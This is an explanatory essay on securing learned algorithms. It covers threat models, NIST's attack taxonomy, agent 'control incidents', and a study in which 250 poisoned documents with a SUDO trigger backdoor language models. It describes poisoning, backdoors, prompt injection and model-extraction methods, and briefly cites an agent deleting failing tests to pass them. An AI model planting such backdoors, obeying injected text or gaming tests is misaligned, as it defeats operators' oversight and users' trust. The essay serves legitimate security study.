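# Securing the algorithms of intelligent systems: the problem and the categories of threat

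## What has to be protected, and what it means for a learned algorithm to be secure

An intelligent system is one that bases its decisions at least partly on a model learned from data. Examples include spam filters, fraud detectors, the software that recognises road signs in a car, and assistants that run on large language models. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the function fits a set of examples. After training, the numbers usually stay fixed, and a program uses them to turn each new input into an output. The system's algorithm consists of the training procedure, the learned model and the code that runs the model.

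Research on the security of such algorithms studies how someone could deliberately make them act wrongly, and how to prevent it. The field is a little over twenty years old, and spam filters were among the first targets it studied. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) recounts a trick that John Graham-Cumming described in 2004. The attacker trains a second spam filter on feedback from the first, then uses it to find words that get spam past the first. This works without breaking into the mail server or changing the first filter's code or learned parameters.

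### How a learned algorithm differs from a written program

A programmer who wants to stop card fraud might write a rule that refuses any payment above 5,000 euros from a device the customer has never used. A colleague can read the rule, argue about it and test it with a payment of 5,001 euros. If somebody changes the threshold, the source code history shows it.

Nobody writes the rule in a learned fraud detector. The bank collects past payments, each with a label ("fraud" or "legitimate"), and runs a procedure that searches a family of functions F for the one with the smallest total error on those examples:

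f* = the f in F that minimises Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a payment, yᵢ is its label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Barreno and colleagues present this standard formula along with its assumption of stationarity, which means that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. An attacker has good reason to break that assumption, and can do so by changing the training examples or by choosing unusual inputs after training. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) trace most attacks to the resulting mismatch between the two distributions.

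Control over the system's behaviour has moved from source code to data, an observation that *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) takes from earlier work on software quality. In the bank's case, anyone who can get records into the payment history has some influence over later decisions, and that includes every customer.

A complete specification is usually missing too. If the bank could write down which payments are fraudulent, it would program that rule directly. Instead it has examples, and nothing specifies what the function should do between them. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) describes a medical insurer whose model sorts applicants into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the record of someone who is merely short-sighted, the model must still pick one of the three, even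 if it has learned its data perfectly. Papernot points out that people expect correct predictions on inputs that nobody has vouched for.

Large models are also hard to inspect. An analyst can read a linear model with twenty weights, but a large neural network has far too many. Kaspersky's *Models*, a guide from the security company, puts the count at "sometimes trillions" and gives hidden, undocumented functionality as one reason why models are a major route of attack. Kaspersky sells security products, so its ranking of dangers deserves some caution, but the size of the models is not in dispute. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but nobody can work out from a large parameter file the full list of inputs on which the model will misbehave.

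Developers therefore test learned algorithms instead of reading them, but testing can miss errors too. Papernot and colleagues explain why with the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which sets out when a learner can be expected to succeed. The theory's guarantee is about expected loss, an average over the inputs that ordinarily occur. A model could reach 100% accuracy and still be wrong throughout regions that ordinary data never includes. An attacker, who can choose the input, will look for these regions, even though honest customers will never encounter them.

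### The parts an attacker can reach

An attacker can target six things: the training data, the training procedure, the parameters, the running code, the inputs, and the surrounding system of sensors, databases, networks, hardware and people. Papernot and colleagues show how these connect in a self-driving car. A camera records a scene, software turns the picture into numbers, the model outputs "stop sign", and the car brakes. An attacker could interfere with the collection or processing of the image, corrupt the model, or tamper with its output before it reaches the brakes.

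For attacks on training, the same survey distinguishes injection, which adds examples to the data, from modification, which alters existing examples. It calls tampering with the learning procedure itself "logic corruption", and describes an attacker who can do this as very powerful and hard to defend against. The US standards agency NIST keeps a much fuller catalogue of attack types.

Computer security has long divided its aims into confidentiality (people without permission cannot learn the protected thing), integrity (nobody can corrupt it without permission) and availability (people entitled to use it can do so when needed). For a learned algorithm, the meaning of each aim depends on which part is being protected.

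| Part | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Outsiders cannot recover the records, or learn whether a given person is among them | Records and labels are genuine and approved | The producer can reach the data to retrain or investigate |
| Training procedure | Settings that the producer keeps private stay private | The procedure runs as designed | Training finishes, on the intended machines |
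| Parameters | Outsiders cannot copy or reconstruct the model | The numbers in use are the approved ones | The running code can load them |
| Running code | Keys and private rules stay hidden | The code computes the function that the producer released | Answers arrive within the time limit |
| Inputs | Users' queries stay private | What reaches the model reflects the real situation | Sensors and data feeds keep delivering |
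| Surrounding system | Outputs and logs reach only the people entitled to them | An output triggers the right action and no other | The service as a whole stays up |

Availability is the least natural of the three columns. Papernot and colleagues call it "ill defined for a model in isolation" because it only makes sense for the system around the model.

One kind of security failure can also lead to another. Papernot gives the example of a network controller that relies on a learned intrusion detector. Attackers who fool the detector (an integrity failure) may take down the whole network (an availability failure). Confidentiality failures can also make integrity attacks easier. An attacker who sends a model enough well-chosen queries can build a substitute copy, search the copy for inputs that fool it, and use those inputs on the original. This often works because different models make many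 of the same errors. Papernot concludes that secrecy provides limited security, and Barreno and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses.

### File integrity and behavioural integrity

The word "integrity" covers two properties, and a learned system can have one without the other. File integrity means that the stored model, code or data is bit for bit what its producer released. Operators usually check it with a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. With a good cryptographic checksum, nobody can in practice alter the file and keep the number the same, so an operator who recomputes it and gets the published value knows the file is unchanged since its release. Behavioural integrity means that the algorithm's outputs stay within its specification, even when someone tries to push them outside it.

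Suppose a fraud ring opens accounts at the bank and spends a year making small, honest purchases from one obscure merchant category, always for amounts ending in 17 cents. No cardholder disputes them, so the bank's records list them as legitimate. When the bank retrains its detector on the year's records, the training procedure works as intended and sets the parameters to reflect that this combination has never meant fraud. The security team computes a checksum of the new model, signs it and sends the file to every server, where it passes the check. The ring then starts using stolen cards in that merchant category for amounts ending in 17 cents, and the detector approves the payments.

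File integrity held throughout. The bank's own training procedure caused the damage before there was any file to protect, and the checksum then guaranteed that every server had the damaged model.

A model's file can also lose its integrity while its behaviour remains intact. A stray memory error may flip one bit in a parameter file without changing any decision, and a company that compresses a model to fit on a phone deliberately changes nearly every number in it. So file integrity is neither necessary nor sufficient for behavioural integrity. It is still worth checking, because a checksum takes very little computation and, as long as the published value itself is sound, rules out any tampering with the file between the producer and the server.

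### A formal statement

The distinction becomes sharper in symbols. A training procedure A turns data D into parameters θ, and code C uses the parameters to compute an output y from an input x:

θ = A(D)

y = C(θ, x)

Let S(x) be the set of outputs that the specification permits in situation x. For the detector, S(x) is {refuse} when the payment is fraudulent and {approve} when it is legitimate. For an assistant that can send email, the output y may be an action, and S(x) is the set of actions that the user has authorised.

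A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change. Write y′ for the output after the attacker has made some combination of changes to D, A, θ, C and x. The system is secure against that threat model, at a bound ε, if for every situation x and every combination of changes that the threat model allows:

Pr[ y′ is outside S(x) ] < ε

Most of the difficulty comes from the words "for every". If the fraud ring's pattern turns up by chance in one honest payment out of ten million, such payments can add at most 0.0000001 to the model's average error, however the model handles them. That is too small for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. But the ring puts the pattern on all of its payments, and the detector fails on all of them. The model is therefore insecure under the definition at any bound worth setting, even though its average accuracy is excellent.

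The remaining randomness comes from the algorithm. Training often starts from random numbers, and language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a permitted output 999 times and a forbidden one the next time. This greatly helps an attacker who can retry without limit. If each attempt independently has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts is about 63%, so a threat model is incomplete unless it includes the number of attempts.

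The permitted set S(x) depends on the real situation x, even when the system's input misrepresents it. If somebody puts stickers on a stop sign, the camera delivers an altered picture, but the sign is still there and the car must still stop.

No learned algorithm can meet the definition of security unless the threat model limits the attacker's power. An attacker who can replace C can produce any output, and Papernot and colleagues note that an attacker with unlimited power over the training data can teach the learner any function. A theorem by Kearns and Li, which both surveys cite, gives one limit for data. Whatever learning algorithm it uses, a learner can keep its error rate down to ε in the worst case only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training examples. That is about 9% of the examples for an error rate of 10%, and about one example in a thousand for an error rate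 of one in a thousand. Staying under this limit does not guarantee that a particular learner will achieve the error rate. The theorem also concerns average error, whereas the fraud ring cares about a handful of payments and does not need to change the average.

The weakest part of the definition is S, because nobody can write S(x) down in full for fraud, let alone for an assistant's conduct. That is why these algorithms are learned from examples. Operators approximate S with labelled test cases, fixed limits such as "no automatic approval above 10,000 euros", human judgement after the fact and, for some uses, legal requirements. The definition describes what security would consist of but doesn't include a procedure for establishing it.

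The formula does not cover every threat. Stealing a model's parameters breaks confidentiality even though every y stays inside S(x). A system that gives no answer fails the definition only if S(x) excludes silence. If somebody alters y after the code has computed it, on the wire between the model and the brakes, the formula does not apply, and ordinary network security has to protect y.

### What a control can see before operation and during it

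A control before operation is a check or protection applied to the data, code or model before the system is used. D, A, θ and C are all fixed at that stage. Staff can trace where records came from, review the training code, compare checksums, and run the model on as many inputs as they have time for. Barreno and colleagues suggest a test set of known attacks, variants of those attacks and random points close to them. If a newly trained detector misses a disproportionate number of these, somebody may have interfered with its training.

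But testers have to guess the attacker's x, because it does not exist yet, and a message of only 100 bytes can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms. A backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, exploits the fact that testers cannot try every input. The fraud ring needed both poisoned data and a matching payment. Each of its honest purchases would have passed inspection, and the model would have passed on every test input that lacked the pattern.

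A control during operation is a check, limit or intervention applied while the system runs. At this stage the defender can inspect the real x and y, along with θ and C in memory, which can differ from the files that passed inspection earlier. Barreno and colleagues propose watching for a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary (the line between what the model accepts and what it rejects), since this could mean that someone is probing for the boundary. Papernot suggests withholding low-confidence predictions, but concedes that attackers will probably adapt to the defender's threshold. This control would also miss a poisoned model's error if the model is confident in it, as it may be when approving an attacker's payment. And an attacker who can lower the model's confidence can make the system withhold answers from honest users, so a control meant to protect integrity can weaken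 availability.

The larger problem is that observing y doesn't reveal whether y belongs to S(x). The bank's monitor sees "approve", but the bank learns whether approval was right only weeks later, when a cardholder opens a statement and complains.

Systems that go on learning while in use make the two kinds of control harder to distinguish, because D and θ keep changing. Papernot proposes repeating the earlier check at every update. The system trains a candidate model on the new batch of data, compares its performance with the current model's on held-out examples, and discards both the candidate and the batch if the difference is too large. This forces an attacker to go slowly but does not stop one who is willing to do so. Barreno and colleagues calculated how much a slow attack requires of the attacker in a deliberately simple case.

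Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of past data. It accepts whatever falls inside, rejects whatever falls outside, and retrains on everything it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept a point that lies outside. In each round the attacker submits points just inside the edge, on the side nearest the target. The detector accepts them, the average shifts a little, and the sphere moves with it. If N honest points held the sphere in place at the start, then moving it by a distance of d radii takes at least

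M = N(eᵈ − 1)

attack points. With 1,000 honest points, one radius costs at least 1,718 attack points, two radii cost 6,389, and three cost about 19,000. The price climbs steeply with distance, which is good news for the defender. The bad news is that every one of those points passes the admission check. A control that looks at points one at a time never fires, while a control that records where the centre of the sphere was last month would see it drifting. The model gives the attacker full knowledge of the detector and assumes that all new data after the start is the attacker's, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and should not be read as estimates for real systems.

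### Four ways of framing the problem

Barreno and colleagues produced the field's first widely used classification of attacks, which has three axes. Influence is causative if the attacker alters training through the data, and exploratory if the attacker only probes or analyses the finished learner. Specificity runs from targeted (this one payment must pass) to indiscriminate (any fraudulent payment will do). The security violation is against integrity if bad inputs pass as normal, and against availability if errors of both kinds become so common that the system is useless and its administrator switches it off. The fraud ring's scheme is a targeted causative integrity attack. In terms of the formula, the classification covers changes to D and choices of x. It leaves out attackers who edit θ or C directly, and it does not address how raw events become the numbers that the learner receives.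 It also has no axis for confidentiality, although the paper mentions that a decision boundary can leak information about the training data. Barreno and colleagues describe their section on defences as speculative. In later work, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues use the term "secure learning" for an algorithm that performs well in adversarial conditions, which is the formal statement above without a specified threat model or bound.

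Ten years after the first map, Papernot and colleagues widened it to the whole pipeline, from sensor to action. They added confidentiality and privacy, and they sorted attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows something about the model's internals or its training data, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or work from past inputs and outputs. Most of the attacks they work through concern classifiers, and they set aside theft of data during training as a traditional access-control problem. Chen and Babar object that this scope is limited to learning algorithms and their training data and is now outdated. They want security work at every stage of development, from requirements to maintenance. Their objection is fair to the catalogue of attacks, where nearly everything enters through training examples or inputs, but a bit unfair to the threat model, which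 includes the sensors and the final action. The 52 papers on threats that Chen and Babar collected suggest that the whole field has a similar focus, since 30 concerned attacks on models, 15 attacks on data, and 7 attacks on the surrounding system.

In *Some approaches to the analysis of factors affecting the information security of artificial intelligence systems*, Zatsarinny and Suchkov (2023) of the Russian Academy of Sciences consider systems meant for state use. They argue that the main threat specific to such systems lies in the training procedures, because training configures both the inference algorithms and the information base and can change both. Other framings treat training as one entry among many. A false record in an ordinary database gives a wrong answer to whoever looks it up, but a false record in the training data D can alter the parameters θ and so change the system's answers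 about other records. The argument seems right about how learned systems differ from older software, but a security budget based on it would be lopsided, since the stickers on the stop sign work even against a model whose training was not tampered with. Suchkov (2024), in *The lifecycle of cyberattacks on machine learning system vulnerabilities*, takes a broader view and derives the stages of an attack from data on real attacks against well-known systems.

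Xueqi Cheng and colleagues give the widest framing in the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), where they propose three aims for "intelligent algorithm safety". Trustworthiness concerns the algorithm's internal decision-making, regulatability concerns the algorithm as a service that people use, and controllability concerns risk across a whole society of people and machines that depend on each other. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which helps to explain the breadth. One research problem Cheng and colleagues pose is how to determine the "trust region" of an uncertain algorithm, which is close to asking for which x the bound above holds. The formula does not cover the other two aims, which extend to who may inspect and correct a system in use and what happens when many systems interact. None of the three aims depends on an attacker with stated powers,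 so an engineer could not tell from them alone whether a given fraud detector is secure against a given fraud ring. The threat model of Papernot and colleagues is the most useful of the four framings for that purpose.

All four deal more with preventing a wrong output than with what happens after one. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes recovery and the capacity to evolve alongside robustness and defence, and calls for all of these across training, deployment, operation and updating. The formal statement limits the probability of a forbidden output, but it has no term for how quickly someone notices one or whether the payment can still be reversed.

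## How NIST sorts attacks on learning systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a list of attacks that a bank, for example, could use as a starting point for its fraud detector's threat model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems into named and numbered classes. Following the list is voluntary.

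Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024, but their taxonomy covers only the attacks that researchers study most and that currently work. It leaves out attacks on the computers and networks around a model, which ordinary cybersecurity catalogues already cover.

### The five axes

NIST classifies attacks by five attributes: the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

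NIST sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack occurs and the attacker's goal. The system is either predictive, which means it outputs a label or a number, as a fraud detector does, or generative, which means it produces new content, as a chatbot does. The attack occurs during training or deployment. The attacker usually aims to violate availability, integrity or privacy. NIST uses "privacy" for what the rest of computer security calls confidentiality, so theft of a model counts as a privacy compromise even if the model contains no information about any person.

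For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, most of which match a symbol in the formal statement above. Training data control lets the attacker change part of D, model control lets them change θ, and testing data control lets them change x. Source code control lets them alter the learning program or the libraries it relies on. Query access lets them only send inputs and read the answers. Unlike the others, "label limit" is a restriction on an attacker who can add training examples that somebody else labels.

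NIST classifies attacks partly by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Papernot and colleagues define "white-box" more loosely, so an attack that is white-box in their survey can be gray-box in NIST's scheme. Vassilev and colleagues justify studying white-box attacks as a way to test defences against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, since these require only the access ordinary users have.

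The fraud ring from the previous section shows how the axes work together. It attacks a predictive system, and its goal is an integrity violation. It acts at the training stage through honest purchases and at the deployment stage through payments with stolen cards. It controls some training data and its own later inputs, but the bank assigns the labels, and does so correctly. The ring knows little beyond the fact that the bank retrains on its own records. NIST calls this a clean-label backdoor. Whoever runs the training code can also insert a backdoor, which is a risk for companies that outsource training.

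### The categories

The index for predictive systems has 16 entries. Seven are integrity violations, five by poisoning and two by evasion (altering an input so that the model makes an error). Four others concern availability, and four concern privacy. The last is model poisoning through the supply chain, where a supplier delivers a model that already contains something malicious.

The generative index has 20 entries and adds one goal, misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a developer places on a model to prevent harmful uses. Most of the new entries exist because generative systems take instructions in ordinary language and connect to other software. These entries include prompt injection, extraction of the operator's hidden instructions, leaks from other users' conversations, and the compromise of connected resources. The table merges some closely related entries, and its examples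 are illustrative.

| Category | What the attacker changes | Stage | Property violated | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | Availability or integrity | Mislabelled messages teach a spam filter to block ordinary mail |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | Training | Integrity | A few false records lead a detector to clear one particular account |
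| Backdoor poisoning | Training data and later inputs | Training and deployment | Integrity; in generative systems also privacy | The fraud ring's payments ending in 17 cents |
| Model poisoning | The parameters | Training or supply chain | Availability or integrity | A supplier ships a road-sign model with altered weights |
| Evasion | An input | Deployment | Integrity | Stickers on a stop sign |
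| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own request | Deployment | Availability, integrity, privacy or misuse | A user words a request so that an assistant drops its restrictions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Content that the system reads | Deployment | Availability, integrity or privacy | Hidden text in an email makes an assistant forward the mailbox |
| Energy-latency attack | An input | Deployment | Availability | A sentence keeps a translation service busy far longer than usual |
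| Model extraction | Nothing | Deployment | Privacy | A rival rebuilds a credit-scoring model from its scores |
| Data reconstruction or extraction | Nothing | Deployment | Privacy | A chatbot repeats a home address from its training text |
| Membership inference | Nothing | Deployment | Privacy | An employer learns that a clinic's model trained on an applicant's record |
| Property inference | Nothing | Deployment | Privacy | A competitor works out what share of a bank's past payments were fraud |
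| Prompt extraction | Nothing | Deployment | Privacy | A customer gets a shop's assistant to print its hidden instructions |

A checksum is useless against the last five rows, because the attacker only asks questions and every file stays as it was.

### Copying a model through its answers

Suppose the bank's detector is a linear model with twenty weights, which multiplies each feature of a payment by a weight and adds a constant:

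score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

An attacker who can submit test payments and see exact scores first sends one with every feature set to zero, which returns b. Setting only the first feature to 1 returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b gives w₁. Repeating this for each remaining feature recovers the whole model in 21 queries. A real payment form won't accept all zeros, but any 21 payments with independent equations will work, because the model has only 21 unknowns.

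The bank could hide the scores and show only "approve" or "refuse". Each answer then carries at most one bit, but the attacker can start with an approved payment and a refused one, test the payment halfway between them, and keep halving the gap. Twenty answers locate the decision boundary to within about a millionth of the starting distance. Twenty well-chosen points on the boundary determine it, so the attacker needs roughly 400 queries instead of 21, which is inconvenient but hardly protects the model.

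A model's size protects it better, because a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 16 billion bits, and nobody will collect that many through yes-or-no answers. Attackers therefore tend to copy a large model's behaviour by training a substitute model on many of its answers, as in Papernot's account. The copy is good on the kinds of questions the attacker asked but may be poor on others.

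Vassilev and colleagues define model extraction broadly enough to include learning something about a model's architecture. Their index lists it only for predictive systems, so anyone using the generative index as a checklist for a chatbot would miss it, although the substitute method works on any system that answers questions. NIST may still correct parts of the index, because the report's official page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins.

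### Recovering the training data

A model can also reveal the records behind it. Take a company whose salary model, for a team of nine, simply returns the average, 40,000 euros. A tenth person joins, the company retrains, and the answer changes to 42,000. Anyone who saw both answers can compute the newcomer's salary:

10 × 42,000 − 9 × 40,000 = 60,000

Real models combine their records in more complicated ways, but they leak information for the same reason, because their parameters depend on individual records. Data reconstruction means inferring the content of training records, as in this example. Membership inference means inferring only whether a record was in the training set. If a diagnostic model is 99.9% confident about one patient's exact record and about 85% confident about very similar ones, the patient's record was probably in the training set. If the training data came from a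 clinic that treats a single disease, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Encrypting the data during training doesn't solve this. Cryptographic methods can hide the records and parameters from everyone who takes part in training, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the finished model may still leak them to people who query it. The salary calculation would work just as well on a model trained under perfect encryption. Access controls on the database don't help either, since the attacker never touches it.

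An attacker can also work so slowly that a limit on queries per hour would never trigger. *Безопасность искусственного интеллекта* ("Security of Artificial Intelligence"), Shoitov's (2025) slides for Russia's Ministry of Digital Development, describes someone who queries a model only occasionally and gradually collects enough to rebuild the data.

### Making a system slow or useless

Some inputs take much more computation to process than others, and an energy-latency attack sends a system those inputs. If a server needs 10 milliseconds for an ordinary request, it can handle 100 a second. An attacker who finds inputs that take 200 milliseconds can use all of its capacity with five a second, too few to look like a flood. By March 2025 researchers had developed such attacks for neural networks across many image and language tasks, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the attacks require only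 black-box access.

An attacker can also deny people a service by making its answers worthless. NIST, like Barreno and colleagues, classes poisoning with this aim as an availability attack. The attacker may not need to touch the training data. In *Modeling Scenarios of Destructive Impact on the Integrity of Machine Learning Models*, Menisov and Lomako (2025) altered the input to five language models that answer questions, sort news, find names, search text or detect fake stories. They made 100 altered texts per model by replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, inserting invisible characters or changing the order of characters.

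The question-answering model started with an F-measure of 0.932. The F-measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. The score fell to 0.894 when lookalikes replaced 1% of the characters, to 0.645 at 5%, and to 0.342 at 10%. Invisible characters at 10% lowered it to 0.289. All five models scored below 0.4 under both treatments at 10%, a level Menisov and Lomako call critical. These are small models of older designs, so we can infer little about current assistants from the exact figures.

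### Attacks that fit more than one category

NIST would classify those lookalike letters as evasion, and therefore as an integrity violation. But a question-answering service with a score of 0.289 is useless to its customers, which is effectively an availability failure. Integrity is the natural label if the attacker alters one message to get it past a filter, but availability fits better if the attacker can use the same technique to alter everybody's messages.

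The index also lists some attacks more than once, and does so much more often for generative systems than for predictive ones. The 20 generative entries share only 13 identification numbers because the same attack can appear under several goals. Direct prompt injection appears under all four (availability, integrity, privacy and misuse) and indirect prompt injection under three. In the predictive index, only clean-label poisoning repeats a number. Model poisoning has the opposite problem in the predictive index, where it has three different numbers depending on whether it damages availability, damages integrity or arrives through a supplier.

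I think any scheme that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal will fail to separate techniques that can serve every goal. Someone who fools a road-sign classifier gets one wrong label, so the technique largely determines the damage. But someone who gets a language model to follow their text as an instruction can make it do anything the system is able to do. The index also lists "supply chain" beside availability and integrity, which is confusing because it describes a route into the system rather than a goal.

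The capabilities axis is more useful to a defender because a defender can limit what attackers are able to do, but not what they want. The bank can decide who may write to its payment history, who may replace a parameter file, and how much detail its system's answers contain.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) makes the broader complaint that NIST's taxonomy and similar frameworks each cover "only slices" of the threats, which it says also include harmful content and collusion between AI agents. Cisco was promoting its own framework, and two Cisco employees had worked on NIST's. Still, the objection about agents was reasonable at the time.

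### Systems that act through tools

An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as browsing the web, running commands or sending email. The March 2025 report mentions agents in several places, but its section on their security is less than a page long.

The successor uses different vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* that the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, websites and reports. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so an "SI system" in a NIST document need not be unusually intelligent. Agencies don't have to revise older documents.

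On 9 November 2026, Hamin and four colleagues (2026) published a draft of the next edition, again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for comment until 18 December. All five had worked on the March 2025 report. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, and has a separate index of attacks on agents alongside the general one. It keeps the hierarchy of learning methods, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge.

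A separate index makes sense because an agent's output is an action, and the harm depends on what the agent is permitted to access. The same injected sentence might make a chatbot without tools reply rudely and make an assistant with access to a bank account transfer money. Although the transfer causes a financial loss, the formal statement treats both as outputs outside S(x).

### Harm without an outside attacker

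Suppose an agent is told to make a program pass its tests, and it deletes the tests that fail. If nobody poisoned its data or injected a prompt, the March 2025 taxonomy does not cover this failure. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. Their integrity list for generative systems includes "misaligned outputs", but in a catalogue of attacks that presumably means outputs that an attacker provokes.

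In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST's AI centre also asked for comments by March 2026 on three sources of risk: hostile data that an agent reads, insecure models such as poisoned ones, and agents that do harm without adversarial input. The last includes specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of its task but defeats its purpose, as the agent with the deleted tests did.

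By October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies had named this kind of harm an "SI control incident", according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Their document defines the term as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an agent follows an injected prompt or a deliberately planted backdoor, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and it belongs with the attacks.

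The distinction between a control incident and an attack is clear in principle, but an investigator may have trouble applying it. If the logs show that an agent copied a customer database to an outside server, this was an attack only if someone planted an instruction, perhaps on a web page that has since changed or in training data from two years earlier. Some cases will also be mixed, as when an attacker injects a request for one file and the agent copies the whole folder.

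NIST's attack taxonomy lists misuse as an attacker's goal, but the agency may group it with malfunctions elsewhere. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering guidance with one part for cybersecurity incidents and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Behavioural integrity does not depend on whether an attacker exists. The formal statement allows any attacker to change nothing, so an agent that leaves S(x) on its own also fails the test.

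### Two Russian threat models

NIST's taxonomy does not classify attacks by severity, and Vassilev and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. Menisov and Lomako, of the Mozhaisky Military Space Academy in St Petersburg, try to predict the scale of the damage. They start from the premise that standard software checks cannot detect unauthorised changes to a model because it is a large array of numbers. This is true of changes that enter through training, but a checksum does detect tampering after release. The threats they consider include poisoning, theft of training data, adversarial inputs and replacement of the whole model.

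They borrow their mathematics from epidemiology. In the standard SIR model, people are susceptible, infected or recovered. Menisov and Lomako put neurons, the basic computing units of a neural network, in the place of people. In common notation, neuron i follows

dSᵢ/dt = −β Sᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Iⱼ

dIᵢ/dt = β Sᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Iⱼ − γ Iᵢ

dRᵢ/dt = γ Iᵢ

where Aᵢⱼ records which neurons are connected, β reflects how strongly the network is connected and γ how well it is protected. Damage spreads quickly if β is large and dies out if γ is. They simulated 100 rounds at infection levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, compared the results with the altered texts at 1%, 5% and 10%, and report that the two agree.

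Their own measurements give reason for doubt. With 10% of characters affected, the question-answering model scored 0.342 for lookalike letters and 0.765 for reordered ones. A single infection level cannot predict both scores, so the infection model needs separate settings for each kind of attack, which can only be found by running the attack. It is also unclear what spreads, since altered text doesn't change the question-answering model's parameters and the next clean question gets a normal answer. The analogy would suit damage that persists and propagates, such as when a system retrains on its own corrupted outputs, but the experiments don't test that.

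Their scale of degradation is more useful than the epidemic. It runs from insignificant (a score above 0.8) to critical (below 0.4), and a company could use it to decide which of NIST's categories to deal with first.

The other Russian scheme, a working list for developers, is a matrix of 61 security threats in building software with machine-learning models and 141 available countermeasures. Shoitov presented it in May 2025. It comes from Gazinformservice, a member of a Russian consortium for research on AI security. The bank Sberbank has a separate model of 70 threats to predictive and generative systems, covering the stages from data collection to integration with other applications.

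A total of 61 or 70 threats, compared with NIST's much shorter lists, is not a measure of thoroughness, because the total depends on how finely the compiler divides the threats and whether ordinary software faults count. A matrix about software development can include faults in the surrounding code that NIST leaves to other catalogues. The matrix also gives a little over two countermeasures per threat on average, which serves a different reader, an engineer who wants to know what to install.

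The consortium is also preparing a threat matrix for critical infrastructure and state information systems, with pilots in three regions. The pilot systems include a speech-recognition service in Novosibirsk and a generative model in Tatarstan. Each region fills in a questionnaire about its system, then the consortium draws up a threat model and tests the system. If a new threat turns up, the developers look for a countermeasure.

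## Poisoning a language model with a fixed number of documents

Researchers used to express the amount of training data an attacker must control to poison a large language model as a percentage. These models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. Post-training on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples then turns them into assistants. Earlier studies of attacks on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so a fixed share means more documents, and larger models therefore seemed somewhat harder to poison.

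Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it did not hold for the backdoors they tried. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In their main experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model they trained, even though the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

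### The experiment

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computation. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes at half and at double that ratio. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

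Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public-domain text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, came next, followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary list. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(tₖ) )

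where p(tₖ) is the probability that a language model assigns to token k given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the text is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Each poisoned model continued 300 test prompts with and without the trigger. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the level at which the text was noticeably degraded.

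The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. Dividing by the size of the training set gives the attacker's share:

600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%

13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

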